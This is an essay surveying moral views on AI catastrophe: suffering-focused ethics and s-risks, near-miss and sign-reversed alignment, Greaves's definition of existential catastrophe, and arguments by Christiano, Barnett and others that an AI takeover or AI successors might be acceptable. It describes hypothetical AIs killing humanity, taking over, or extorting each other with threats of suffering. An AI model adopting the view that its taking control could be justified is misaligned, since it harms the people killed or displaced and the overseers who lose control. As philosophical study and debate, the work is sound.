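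Suppose the only way to lower the risk is to wait a year. In the basic model, people alive today benefit only if the delay reduces the risk from 20% to about 18% or less. With the real current death rate instead of the model's 1 in 40, a reduction of about 0.6 percentage points is enough. A total utilitarian would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction.

Many proposals would delay AI. Pachocki's proposed limits, for example, would make AI companies stop at certain points until they understood their systems better. Chip export controls and taxes on data centres might also slow AI down, even if governments adopt them for other reasons. Someone who considers only people now alive could support these measures if they added enough safety to justify the delay, but a lower risk of extinction would not be enough by itself.

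Even research that causes no delay might not make the eventual launch safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk at which it is best to launch depends on how fast safety is improving, not on how dangerous AI is today. If a discovery lowered today's risk from 50% to 40%, and research kept removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, a decision-maker who followed the model would launch about two years earlier, and the launch would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone. People now alive would benefit from the earlier launch, but humanity would be no more likely to survive it. Binder likewise warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk if selfish actors use them.

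## Do views that put the prevention of suffering first support avoiding AI catastrophe?

Extinction would prevent future human suffering, so someone who cares mainly about suffering has to compare how much there would be after an AI catastrophe with how much there would be if humanity survived, as well as considering what humanity would lose.

### Four ways to give suffering priority

Toby Ord distinguishes four forms of negative utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on wellbeing but gives suffering priority over happiness.

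- On the absolute form, only suffering counts.
- On the lexical form, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. It can only decide between outcomes that contain equal suffering.
- On the threshold form, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh.
- On the weak form, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but it takes more than an equal amount.

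| Form | Everyone is very happy | Everyone is very happy, but one person has a headache | 99% are very happy, 1% are in agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Equally good | Worse | Worse |
| Lexical | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Threshold | Better | Better | Worse |
| Weak | Better | Better | Depends on the weight |

*How three large populations compare with an empty world, if agony is above the threshold.*

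In the last case, suppose that the happy people are as happy as the others are miserable. On the weak form, this world is then better than an empty one if suffering counts for less than 99 times as much as happiness. On the other three forms, the empty world is better. Any long future will almost certainly include some people in agony, so on these three forms an empty world is better than any future we can realistically expect. But human extinction would not necessarily leave the world empty, because wild animals would still suffer, and so might any AIs that replaced us.

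Anthony DiGiovanni defends strong forms of priority for suffering by pointing to a conclusion that the total view can't avoid. On the total view, a world of very happy people with no suffering is worse than a world with a much larger number of people in torment, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. A weak priority for suffering doesn't help much, because if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the second world only needs ten times as many people with lives barely worth living.

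The strong forms have their own unwelcome implications. The absolute and lexical forms imply that a paradise containing a single headache is worse than nothing existing at all. The threshold form avoids this, but it implies that at some point a slight increase in suffering makes it too great for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

### How could there be more suffering than there is now?

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, technology has already enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth, even though it has plausibly improved the average human life. One example is factory farming, which people adopted to get cheap meat, not to hurt animals. A civilisation that settled space with the same indifference could cause far more harm. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that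 s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability.

An AI takeover could cause suffering on this scale even if the AI were not cruel. An AI that settled space to get more resources might create sentient programs because they were efficient workers, or simulate the evolution of animals to learn from it. If it were indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to avoid creating minds that suffered. AIs competing for control might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from each other. Humans who stayed in control could cause similar harm if they created digital minds for work or entertainment.

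Philosophers disagree about whether programs can suffer. Lukas Gloor thinks that even a 5% chance of programs suffering matters a great deal, because there could be so many such programs.

He uses a comparison to explain why people who put suffering first should concentrate on the worst futures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues as it is now, and a 10% chance that a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with misery. If the second future contains a million times as much suffering as the first, lowering its probability by one percentage point prevents 100,000 times as much expected suffering as turning the first future into a paradise.

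An s-risk can occur even if most lives are good. If 99% of an enormous population flourished and 1% suffered terribly, many people would consider that future a great success, but it could still contain far more suffering than Earth does today.

### Gloor's case for treating AI differently

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. Whether a view is downside-focused therefore depends on facts as well as values. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, would hold a downside-focused view if she had good reason to think the future will be very bad and nobody can fill it with happiness. Gloor does not think the evidence supports that much pessimism. He estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it gives preventing extreme suffering about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as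 much weight as creating the greatest possible happiness. The absolute, lexical and threshold forms all qualify, as do the more extreme versions of the weak form.

These numbers are very rough. There is no natural unit for comparing happiness with suffering, and presumably nobody has experienced the extremes of either. Many people think the worst pains are much stronger than the greatest joys, but evolution might explain this. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi point out that an animal can lose all chance of reproducing within minutes, while nothing can improve its chances as much that quickly. Animals therefore needed intense pain more than intense joy. Minds that did not evolve this way might be capable of happiness as intense as our worst suffering.

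One reader objected that Gloor's category includes people who disagree about almost everything. Someone who holds the absolute form might welcome the end of the world, while someone who gives suffering only a little extra weight will nearly always agree with a classical utilitarian. Gloor replied that the category includes only views that give suffering enough extra weight, and that these tend to support the same kinds of work on the long-term future.

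He then considers pandemics and nuclear war, which would probably kill many people without causing extinction. He thinks there is roughly an 80% to 90% chance that a large catastrophe of this kind would only delay the settlement of space. Preventing one therefore makes space settlement more likely, which is bad on a downside-focused view, but it also prevents a damaged civilisation from rebuilding with worse values or more conflict.

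If humanity will settle space unless a catastrophe stops it, and has a 90% chance of recovering from one, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering only if the rebuilt civilisation would cause at least 11% more suffering than ours. If the chance of recovery is 80%, it would have to cause at least 25% more. Gloor thinks the rebuilt civilisation would probably be worse, but tentatively concludes that the difference is too small, so preventing these catastrophes seems to him unpromising on downside-focused views, and possibly harmful. He is more confident that, on these views, it would be bad to do something that only helped humanity recover from collapse.

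Extinction caused by AI is different because, as Greaves and MacAskill also argued, the future could have a large population whether or not AI wiped out humanity. If people gave the AI compassionate goals, it might still run simulations or use sentient programs, but it would give up some efficiency to avoid making them suffer. Gloor therefore thinks that work on AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, is probably good on downside-focused views.

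He expects the research to have a roughly neutral or slightly positive effect overall if researchers pay little attention to the worst possible failures, and a strongly positive effect if they make avoiding those failures a priority. He is more optimistic about AI policy, since careful and cooperative development seems good whether someone wants to create happiness or prevent suffering.

### When AI is almost aligned

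Alignment work could also increase suffering. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, describes the danger of a "near miss", in which developers get human values almost right. An AI that tries to fill the universe with happy people will create a great many minds, and a mistake about what makes them happy could leave them with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. An AI designed only to make paperclips might create few minds, because they aren't part of its goal.

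In Tomasik's most extreme example, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but an error reverses the sign, so the AI tries to make the world as bad as possible by human standards. A more accurate description would make the result worse. He hopes the example is unrealistic, but people sometimes make errors of this kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a fraudulent email was "legitimate" when he meant to write "illegitimate". That did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have, because hackers gained access to the account of the campaign's chairman, John Podesta.

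An error that reverses the sign of an AI's goal is especially dangerous for values that oppose suffering. Suppose that, by default, the future will contain only a millionth of the suffering possible. An AI that prevents all suffering can remove only that millionth, while an AI with the sign reversed would create the maximum. On this calculation, a chance of reversal greater than about one in a million outweighs the benefit. The corresponding risk is much smaller for someone who wants to create paperclips, because most futures will contain very few paperclips anyway, so a reversed AI could take little away. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering does more harm than good.

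He also compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of both 0% and 100%. A near miss is unlikely with no alignment research, because the AI's goals would have little to do with human values, and impossible with perfect alignment. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it depending on how much we already have.

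The curve doesn't show the total risk of suffering. An AI that misunderstands happiness might still know that it should avoid torture, while an indifferent AI would have no such restraint. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create fewer sentient beings than humans would. Tomasik thinks it is unclear whether near misses are worse overall than the alternatives.

Gloor describes more ordinary ways an AI could come close to human values and still cause great suffering. The people who control it might hate some group, or think that everyone, including sadists, should get vast resources to use as they like. They might give the AI a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds. An unaligned AI could also threaten an aligned one with whatever humans most want to avoid.

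*The moral blind spot in AI governance* treats flawed human values as a danger separate from human misuse of AI and from uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals. Aligning powerful AI with our current values could make our indifference to some kinds of suffering permanent. The paper calls for developers and policymakers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep those systems under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally based on compassionate values.

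Technical precautions might also help. Independent teams could each specify an AI's goals and compare the results, and error-correcting memory could prevent a stray change from reversing those goals. Tomasik recommends more research on how to avoid AI designs that a small error could turn into something worse than extinction. Gloor thinks early systems should not try to represent human values completely. Developers could instead build systems that accept correction, or a limited system that prevents an arms race and gives people more time to think. These measures would also appeal to people who mainly want a happy future, although they might be less willing to accept delays or limits to avoid the very worst outcomes.

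### Goodness with an upper limit

Someone can reach a very pessimistic conclusion about survival without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness in ordinary life. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a utopia in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives. Many of us would not give up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. One explanation is that goodness has an upper limit and this utopia is already fairly close to it.

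It seems much less plausible that badness has a limit. Suppose that the solar system will be full of beings in excruciating pain unless we use a risky technology. The technology might end civilisation painlessly before this happens, or it might make this hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of making things worse is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this plausible, and think we could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger.

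These two judgments have an alarming consequence when we combine them. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia around one star is already close to the upper limit, adding more stars hardly improves it, but a hell gets worse with each star it fills. If we give an empty future a value of 0 and the best future a value of 1, the worst future would have a value of about −10²² or lower. Let q be the probability of the worst future, and suppose that we get the best one otherwise. The expected value of survival is then

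(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²²

which is negative if q is greater than about 1 in 10²². On this view, promoting extinction might be one of the best things anyone could do.

MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem, not a recommendation. It is a problem for the idea that goodness has an upper limit, which some people use to defend maxipok. Many people find the idea attractive because it stops tiny probabilities of astronomically good outcomes from determining what they should do. But if badness has no limit, tiny probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes can still do so. Someone who thinks it is absurd to hand over her wallet for a tiny chance of a huge reward, as in Pascal's mugging, has a similar reason to doubt that a 1 in 10²² chance of hell should decide whether humanity survives.

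The calculation also compares survival with an empty future, but an AI takeover would not necessarily leave the future empty. If the probability of the worst future is 2 in 10²² after a takeover and 1 in 10²² under human control, the same view implies that preventing the takeover is overwhelmingly important. Swapping the two probabilities would reverse the recommendation, and nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely.

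### Would human survival reduce suffering or increase it?

The research group Sentience Institute notes that giving priority to preventing extinction assumes that humanity's expansion into space would be very good in expectation. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that this expansion would at least be good.

They first ask what would happen if humanity settled space much as it lives now, with farmed and wild animals. In their model, weighting each creature's welfare by its number of neurons gives a positive result, but weighting it by the square root of that number gives a negative one. The square root gives relatively more weight to small animals, many of which die young and painfully. Because the result depends on this choice, they turn to a more general argument about what future people will want.

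Brauner and Grosse-Holz think our descendants will know more and have more time to reflect. These descendants might come to hold the values we would hold after careful thought, or they might value things that we don't care about either way. They are much less likely to value exactly what we think is bad, so they would spend more resources on creating happiness than on creating misery for its own sake. Accidental harm could still be enormous, especially to digital minds that nobody cared about, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think even a little concern for such minds could prevent much of it. They conclude that human settlement of space would be bad in expectation only on views that give suffering relatively strong priority.

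DiGiovanni objects that happiness is harder to create than suffering if, as many people believe, a good life needs many things at once, such as friendship, freedom and knowledge. Intense pain is bad by itself. A future that pursued good things imperfectly might therefore contain a lot of suffering and little happiness. He also expects civilisations that want to spread life to outgrow those that don't, which would increase suffering even if nobody intended it. On strong suffering-focused views, it would not be enough for most future lives to be happy.

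Even on those views, human survival might be better than extinction, because another species or an alien civilisation might settle space in our place and cause more suffering. According to DiGiovanni, if the probability that someone else settles space after our extinction is p, survival is better only if they would cause more than 1/p times as much suffering as we would. For example, if that probability is 20%, they would have to cause more than five times as much. He doubts that the evidence supports a ratio that high.

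The condition is much easier to meet when AI causes the extinction. The AI would probably settle space, so p would be close to 1, and the AI would only have to cause slightly more suffering than humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that nearly all moral views would prefer a civilisation inspired by human values to one run by an AI with arbitrary goals. DiGiovanni very tentatively thinks it plausible that the AI would cause slightly less suffering, because it would have no wish to create sentient beings for their own sake, even though it would have no sympathy for them.

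Humans might also help animals that suffer in the wild, on Earth or on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that we could prevent more suffering in the universe than we would create, assuming that our descendants spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would share after reflection as on the opposite goals. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result. He also calculates that even a one in a million chance of humans spreading wildlife to a million planets like Earth would create as much expected suffering as all the wildlife on Earth.

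Much of the work to prevent extinction also makes smaller catastrophes less likely and encourages countries to cooperate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of avoiding these smaller catastrophes is about half as large as the benefit of avoiding extinction. Rozendal argues that preventing extinction could be worthwhile even if the future would be worse than extinction, because it would also prevent catastrophes that make the future worse still. DiGiovanni replies that working on cooperation directly could usually achieve more of these benefits.

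Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that targeted work against extinction would probably seem neutral or unexciting to someone who gives suffering very strong priority, has unusual values and is unlikely to change her mind. They make an exception for AI, because a misaligned AI would also settle space. This exception agrees with Gloor's conclusion, but it depends on the uncertain comparison between suffering under AI and under humans. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues more generally that if we are deeply ignorant about whether the long-term future would be good, reducing existential risk could be less cost-effective than supporting certain global health charities.

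### The world destruction argument

If an empty world is better than any realistic future, it might seem right to kill everyone. Philosophers have raised this objection to negative utilitarianism since the 1950s. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that the objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering.

Knutsson imagines that someone could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if Earth were already a paradise with no suffering. He finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering. People sometimes think it is permissible to kill an animal in agony, or an attacker who is about to murder someone, but not to kill a contented person to make room for a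 happier one.

Utilitarians of either kind might reply that such cases will never arise in practice. Knutsson thinks this reply helps both theories about equally. A negative utilitarian can point out that killing only humans would leave more room for suffering wild animals, and that intelligent life might evolve again. AI is one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction, but it could also create many more sentient beings than it killed and so greatly increase suffering. A traditional utilitarian can point out that an AI designed to replace us with happier beings might fail and leave the universe empty or full of misery.

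Another defence is that people usually achieve better results if they follow firm moral rules, including a rule against killing. Knutsson rejects this defence for both theories. Even if most people should follow such rules, each theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it had the best consequences.

Knutsson's argument does not make either theory acceptable. Someone could reasonably reject both, hold that people have rights that no sum of happiness or suffering can override, and still think that preventing suffering within the limits of those rights is more urgent than creating happiness. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid a duty to end all life by basing negative utilitarianism on people's needs instead of pleasure and pain. In the continuing debate about Knutsson's comparison, Johan Gustafsson has proposed new objections to negative utilitarianism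 that he thinks do not apply to traditional utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that traditional utilitarianism faces similar but worse cases.

### Why cooperate with people who want a larger future?

Gloor and DiGiovanni both oppose trying to increase the risk of extinction. DiGiovanni thinks that violence would discredit people who want to reduce suffering, and that an attack could cause a catastrophe that left survivors in a more dangerous world. Moral uncertainty is another reason not to try, since most other moral views would strongly condemn it. A person can still choose to work on reducing s-risks rather than preventing extinction, without trying to stop anyone else from protecting humanity.

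Gloor imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future and the other has become pessimistic. If they can't settle the disagreement, the pessimist could start sabotaging the optimist's work, and the optimist could do the same in return. Gloor thinks this would achieve nothing good. Since the two already share the same values, giving everyone the same moral theory would not prevent this kind of conflict.

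Groups with different values may also do better by sharing influence than by fighting for all of it, according to Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). Suppose one group wants a large, happy civilisation, another wants as little suffering as possible, and each has a 50% chance of winning a struggle for control. They could instead agree to settle space but ban practices that cause severe suffering. If each group values this agreement at 80% of complete victory and defeat at nothing, both should prefer the agreement. Tomasik suggests that democracy, trade, moral tolerance and global governance could make such compromises easier.

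The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, also by Tomasik, notes that people who take advantage of others may have to deal with them again. This reason to cooperate is weaker when a single event could settle the future. A group that gained permanent control through AI would no longer need anyone's goodwill, so an agreement would have to give the other side some protection before then.

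Knutsson mentions a reason not to impose one's values by force that does not depend on future dealings. In a very large universe, other people may be facing similar choices and reasoning in similar ways. If someone decides to use force, she has some evidence that they will do the same to impose values she hates. Gloor adds a reason that does not depend on consequences. He thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for their suffering, so a person can give suffering priority and still think it wrong to end humanity against people's wishes.

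Someone who accepts these reasons will care how she prevents suffering. If a future would be wonderful for 99% of its population and terrible for 1%, almost everyone could support helping the 1%, but only people with the strongest suffering-focused views would favour preventing the whole future. Gloor therefore recommends work that both sides can support, such as AI safety that pays special attention to the worst failures, better international cooperation, and greater concern for animals and digital minds.

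The two sides might still divide the same budget differently. Suppose one safety project would raise the chance of a flourishing future from 50% to 55% but leave the chance of astronomical suffering at 1%. Another would cut the chance of astronomical suffering to 0.5% but leave the chance of flourishing unchanged. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would choose the first project, unless the bad future was more than ten times as bad as the good one was good. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight would choose the second, even if the bad future was only as bad as the good one was good.

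## Would an AI takeover count as a catastrophe on every moral view?

An asteroid that killed every human would probably also end civilisation on Earth for good, but an AI that killed every human might not. The AIs would count as "humanity" in Bostrom's broad sense if they could develop language, science, technology and a cumulative culture, as they presumably could. Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", is similarly broad. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Ord does not mean to leave out the value of other animals or of our successors.

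If the AIs went on to reach technological maturity, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroyed most of the future's value. People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether it had done so.

### What does the word "catastrophe" describe?

If we define a catastrophe as an enormous loss of value, nearly everyone will agree that catastrophes are bad, but they may disagree about which events are catastrophes. Similarly, a libertarian and a socialist can both condemn injustice and still disagree about whether high taxes are unjust. If we instead define a catastrophe as an event anyone could recognise, such as AIs taking permanent control of every government and army, fewer people will agree that it would be terrible, but those who do will agree about something substantial.

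An argument can seem stronger than it is if it switches between the two definitions. The claim that every theory considers a catastrophe very bad is safest if "catastrophe" means a great loss of value, but the claim that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe is safest if the word just means an event like a takeover. Accepting both claims in these different senses gives no reason to think that every theory condemns an AI takeover.

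In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys definitions and doubts that either kind is clearly better for people who disagree about values. One candidate definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. A takeover by unconscious machines that killed everyone would be a catastrophe on this definition. But this definition leaves out permanent dictatorships, and Greaves points out that unconscious machines might go on to create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind.

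She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In simplified form, an event qualifies if

V(before) − V(after) > α × [V(before) − V(extinction)]

Here V is expected value, and V(extinction) is the value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. Greaves suggests 90% for α, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

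This works only if extinction would be very bad. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness might value it at −10 and extinction at 0. If α is 50%, the right-hand side is −5. An event that changed nothing would then count as an existential catastrophe, because its loss of value, 0, is greater than −5. Greaves says that people who do not think extinction would be very bad need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be. Such people could still consider a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe.

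Greaves uses expected value because the best future that remains possible is a poor guide. If a dictatorship had a 1% chance of being overthrown, an excellent future would still be possible, but most of the expected value would be gone. The same is true of an AI takeover that left humans a small chance of regaining control. She would count only the losses an event causes, not the bad news it reveals. If we learned years after a takeover that the AIs had never been conscious, the discovery would only be evidence that the takeover had been a catastrophe.

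### Three takeovers on four moral views

Suppose AIs take over and kill everyone now alive. Their civilisation might contain no conscious beings, a great many happy minds with values alien to ours, or a great many miserable ones. The alternative is a long future under human control in which most people are happy. A hedonistic total view, which counts only pleasure and suffering, ranks these futures differently from a view that values distinctively human goods, a rights-based view or a person-affecting view.

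| View | Unconscious machines | Happy minds with alien values | Widespread misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic total view | Far worse | Better or worse, depending on how many minds there are and how happy they are | Far worse, even than an empty future |
| Distinctively human goods | Far worse | Worse, unless the AIs share those goods | Far worse |
| Rights-based view | Wrongs everyone killed | Wrongs everyone killed | Wrongs everyone killed, and perhaps the new minds too |
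| Person-affecting view | Worse for people now alive | Worse for people now alive, though a wide view may find it better overall | Worse for people now alive and bad for the new minds |

*Three AI takeovers compared with continued human control, if the AIs kill everyone now alive.*

Moral views differ most on the happy AI civilisation. Suppose human control would lead to 10 trillion later lives with a wellbeing of 50 each, and the takeover would lead to 100 trillion AIs with a wellbeing of 20 each. On the hedonistic total view, the AI civilisation is worth 2,000 trillion and the human one 500 trillion, a gain of 1,500 trillion. If each of the eight billion people killed also loses 50 units of wellbeing, their deaths subtract 0.4 trillion, or about 0.03% of that gain.

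On a wide person-affecting view, the extra 90 trillion AIs don't count in favour of the takeover. The other 10 trillion are each 30 units worse off than the humans they replace, so the takeover is worse by 300 trillion units, plus the harm of the deaths. If each AI had a wellbeing of 60, the takeover would be better on both views. On a narrow view, the AIs' happiness makes no difference, and the takeover is bad because it kills people who want to live.

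People who value distinctively human goods have to decide what makes those goods human. Finneron-Burns argues that what we mean by "humanity" depends on what we value about humans. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers consciousness, individuality, art, science, philosophy and curiosity as things we might want in a successor. Even a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it might have no use for music. Someone who values music and friendship wherever they occur could welcome some AI civilisations and regret others.

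Nina Panickssery's preference is less flexible. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she compares our evolution from apes with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She would rather have our actual descendants settle space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total value. But she agrees that if human extinction were almost inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a good successor.

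On a rights-based view, the AIs' happiness can't excuse the killing, but a takeover might not involve any killing. *Alignment and succession* mentions that humans could gradually lose power without anybody violating their property rights. Companies might replace their managers with AIs and investors might let AIs handle their money, until no human decided anything important. If the people involved agreed to every step, someone who recognised only rights over property and one's own body would have little to object to, but someone who believed in a right to self-government could object on behalf of people who had never agreed. If the AIs are persons, keeping them under permanent human control might also violate their rights.

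On all four views, the unconscious and miserable civilisations are worse than human control, but some people hold none of these views. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) describes "accelerationists" who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use. They could prefer a brilliant civilisation of unconscious machines to ours. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

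### The case for AI successors

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see take our place. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, a good successor must produce more than 90% of the value that an aligned AI would.

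Christiano thinks that at least some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. He imagines simulating evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. If it comes from the same range of possible civilisations as ours, it is hard to see why it would use the universe worse than we would. He admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build AI.

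He also guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, though he said further thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%. If we apply Greaves's formula to a future that would otherwise go well, a takeover that leaves 25% of the value is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

In *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that an asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave nobody to settle the universe, whereas AIs that killed us could settle it themselves. Bostrom's argument that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth a long delay therefore does not automatically apply to AI. Barnett suspects that people who apply it anyway are usually favouring their own species. He compares an AI takeover to one human generation dying and leaving the world to the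 next.

He does not think killing everyone would be acceptable. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he says human extinction would be "a devastating tragedy" because eight billion people would die, but that it would not be bad on a cosmic scale. For him, the clearest question is whether people alive today should accept the risk of a takeover to get AI's medical benefits sooner. Bostrom's timing models address a similar question.

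Barnett's suspicion does not apply to everyone who worries about AI. A reader replied with results from a survey of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with the resources they have. Among those who considered AI risks a top priority, 36.6% agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 29.6% disagreed. Among all respondents, 22.2% agreed and about 47% disagreed.

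An essay in AI Frontiers treats the same reasoning as an objection to utilitarianism. If AIs could turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than humans can, a total utilitarian would have to give them nearly everything. Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and discuss a compromise in which they receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and the remaining 0.01% could still be enormous. The essay replies that it may be impossible to control the outcome so precisely, and that a utilitarian forced to choose between humans and AIs would probably choose the AIs. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, has estimated that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior, though this is only one person's estimate.

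In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should deliberately give AIs control over most important decisions. The AIs would first have to prove themselves on less important decisions, and there would have to be strong evidence that they were aligned, good at moral philosophy and willing to change their minds. Humans might keep control of nearby resources while the AIs used distant parts of space. Someone could support this proposal and still think that an AI takeover would be a disaster.

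### Would the AIs be conscious, and what would they want?

Barnett relies partly on functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. He finds it hard to believe that AIs more sophisticated than the human brain would have no inner life. *Should The Future Be Human?* expresses more doubt, because consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves and existing AIs have nothing like them. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing an interview about the moral status of AI, say we could be badly mistaken about what it would take for an AI to matter morally.

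Suppose the AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious, and their civilisation would be as valuable as ours if they are and worthless if they aren't. A takeover would then lose 30% of the future's expected value, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe even if α is 50%. But on Bostrom's lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, that loss is equivalent to 3 × 10¹⁵ lives. A total utilitarian would consider preventing it overwhelmingly important, whether or not we called it a catastrophe.

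Barnett replies that an AI civilisation could also turn out to be far more valuable than ours. If it were equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as ours, its expected value would be the same as ours, and a total utilitarian would have no reason to prefer human control. He recommends suspending judgment until we have better evidence. One of his readers objects that Barnett has made a very strong claim about the value of AIs and left it to others to disprove it.

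The AIs' goals may matter more than whether they are conscious, because their goals would determine what they fill the universe with. A conscious AI could deserve our sympathy and still fill it with nothing valuable. Christiano warns against thinking of AIs as our children, since it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies. Few people would be glad to see an automated PepsiCo spread through the galaxy maximising profit.

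In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that people who expect unaligned AIs to create little value often picture a stereotype, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Real AIs learn from human writing, so their goals might be less strange. But if AIs did kill everyone to get control, that would be evidence that they cared little about the wellbeing of at least eight billion conscious beings. They might still value happiness so highly that they thought it justified the deaths, but indifference seems a simpler explanation.

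One argument for handing control to AIs also counts against trusting AIs with arbitrary goals. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the future's value depends on getting difficult moral questions right. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. The ideal future on that view might have only 1% of the value possible on the total view, and the total view's ideal future might be bad on a critical-level view. If even careful moral reasoning can miss so much value, AIs that never cared about morality are unlikely to produce much of it by accident.

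People who think AIs matter as much as humans may therefore still want to influence which AIs inherit the world. One reader suggested to Barnett that we pause development to study what makes AIs cooperative and able to form peaceful coalitions. Barnett doubts the time would be well used. He also thinks a pause would require intrusive government controls, and that a ten-year delay in medical progress could contribute to the early deaths of about a billion people.

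### Does it matter who is replaced?

Even if an AI civilisation would be better than ours, it might be wrong to replace us with it. Another of Barnett's readers said the idea that extinction could be fine if our replacements were happier resembles an excuse for genocide. If classical utilitarianism implies this, the reader considers that a reason to reject the theory. Barnett answered that he does not want AIs to replace anyone by force.

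The comparison with human generations is also incomplete, because parents usually choose to have children, and their children don't kill them to take their place. A takeover would cut people's lives short against their will, which gives a rights-based theorist an objection that does not depend on whether the AIs are conscious, happy or wise.

*Eigenism* (2026) offers a different reason not to replace humanity. On this view, the more closely we are connected to someone, the more weight we should give their wellbeing. Creating billions of interchangeable AIs with no ties to us would therefore add little value, however happy they were. AIs could come to matter more as they became part of our society, and they should not have much autonomy before then. The drawback of this view is that it also gives us less reason to care about human strangers, including people in the distant future.

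Barnett would probably call this favouritism. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound fair. But Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to continue come partly from love of humanity, and people don't normally have to prove that what they love is better than other things. Such love can explain why humans should resist a takeover, but it isn't evidence that the universe would be worse after one. AIs that loved their own civilisation would have a similar reason to protect it from us.

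### A rule that counts only survival

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi consider the view that only extinction has permanent effects. On this view, the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in values eventually fade, so the only way to improve the distant future is to prevent extinction. They argue that this supports a narrower rule than maxipok, which they call Max-PS. The rule is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

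Anyone who followed Max-PS would have no reason to work on AI alignment, even though Ord considers AI the greatest existential risk. A civilisation run by AIs we built would still have originated with humans, even if the AIs had killed us all. Suppose one project would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 5%, and another would lower the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation from 1% to 0.9%. Max-PS would have us fund the second project, because the first doesn't make civilisation more likely to survive. If AIs were better than humans at protecting their civilisation from later disasters, Max-PS could even favour a takeover.

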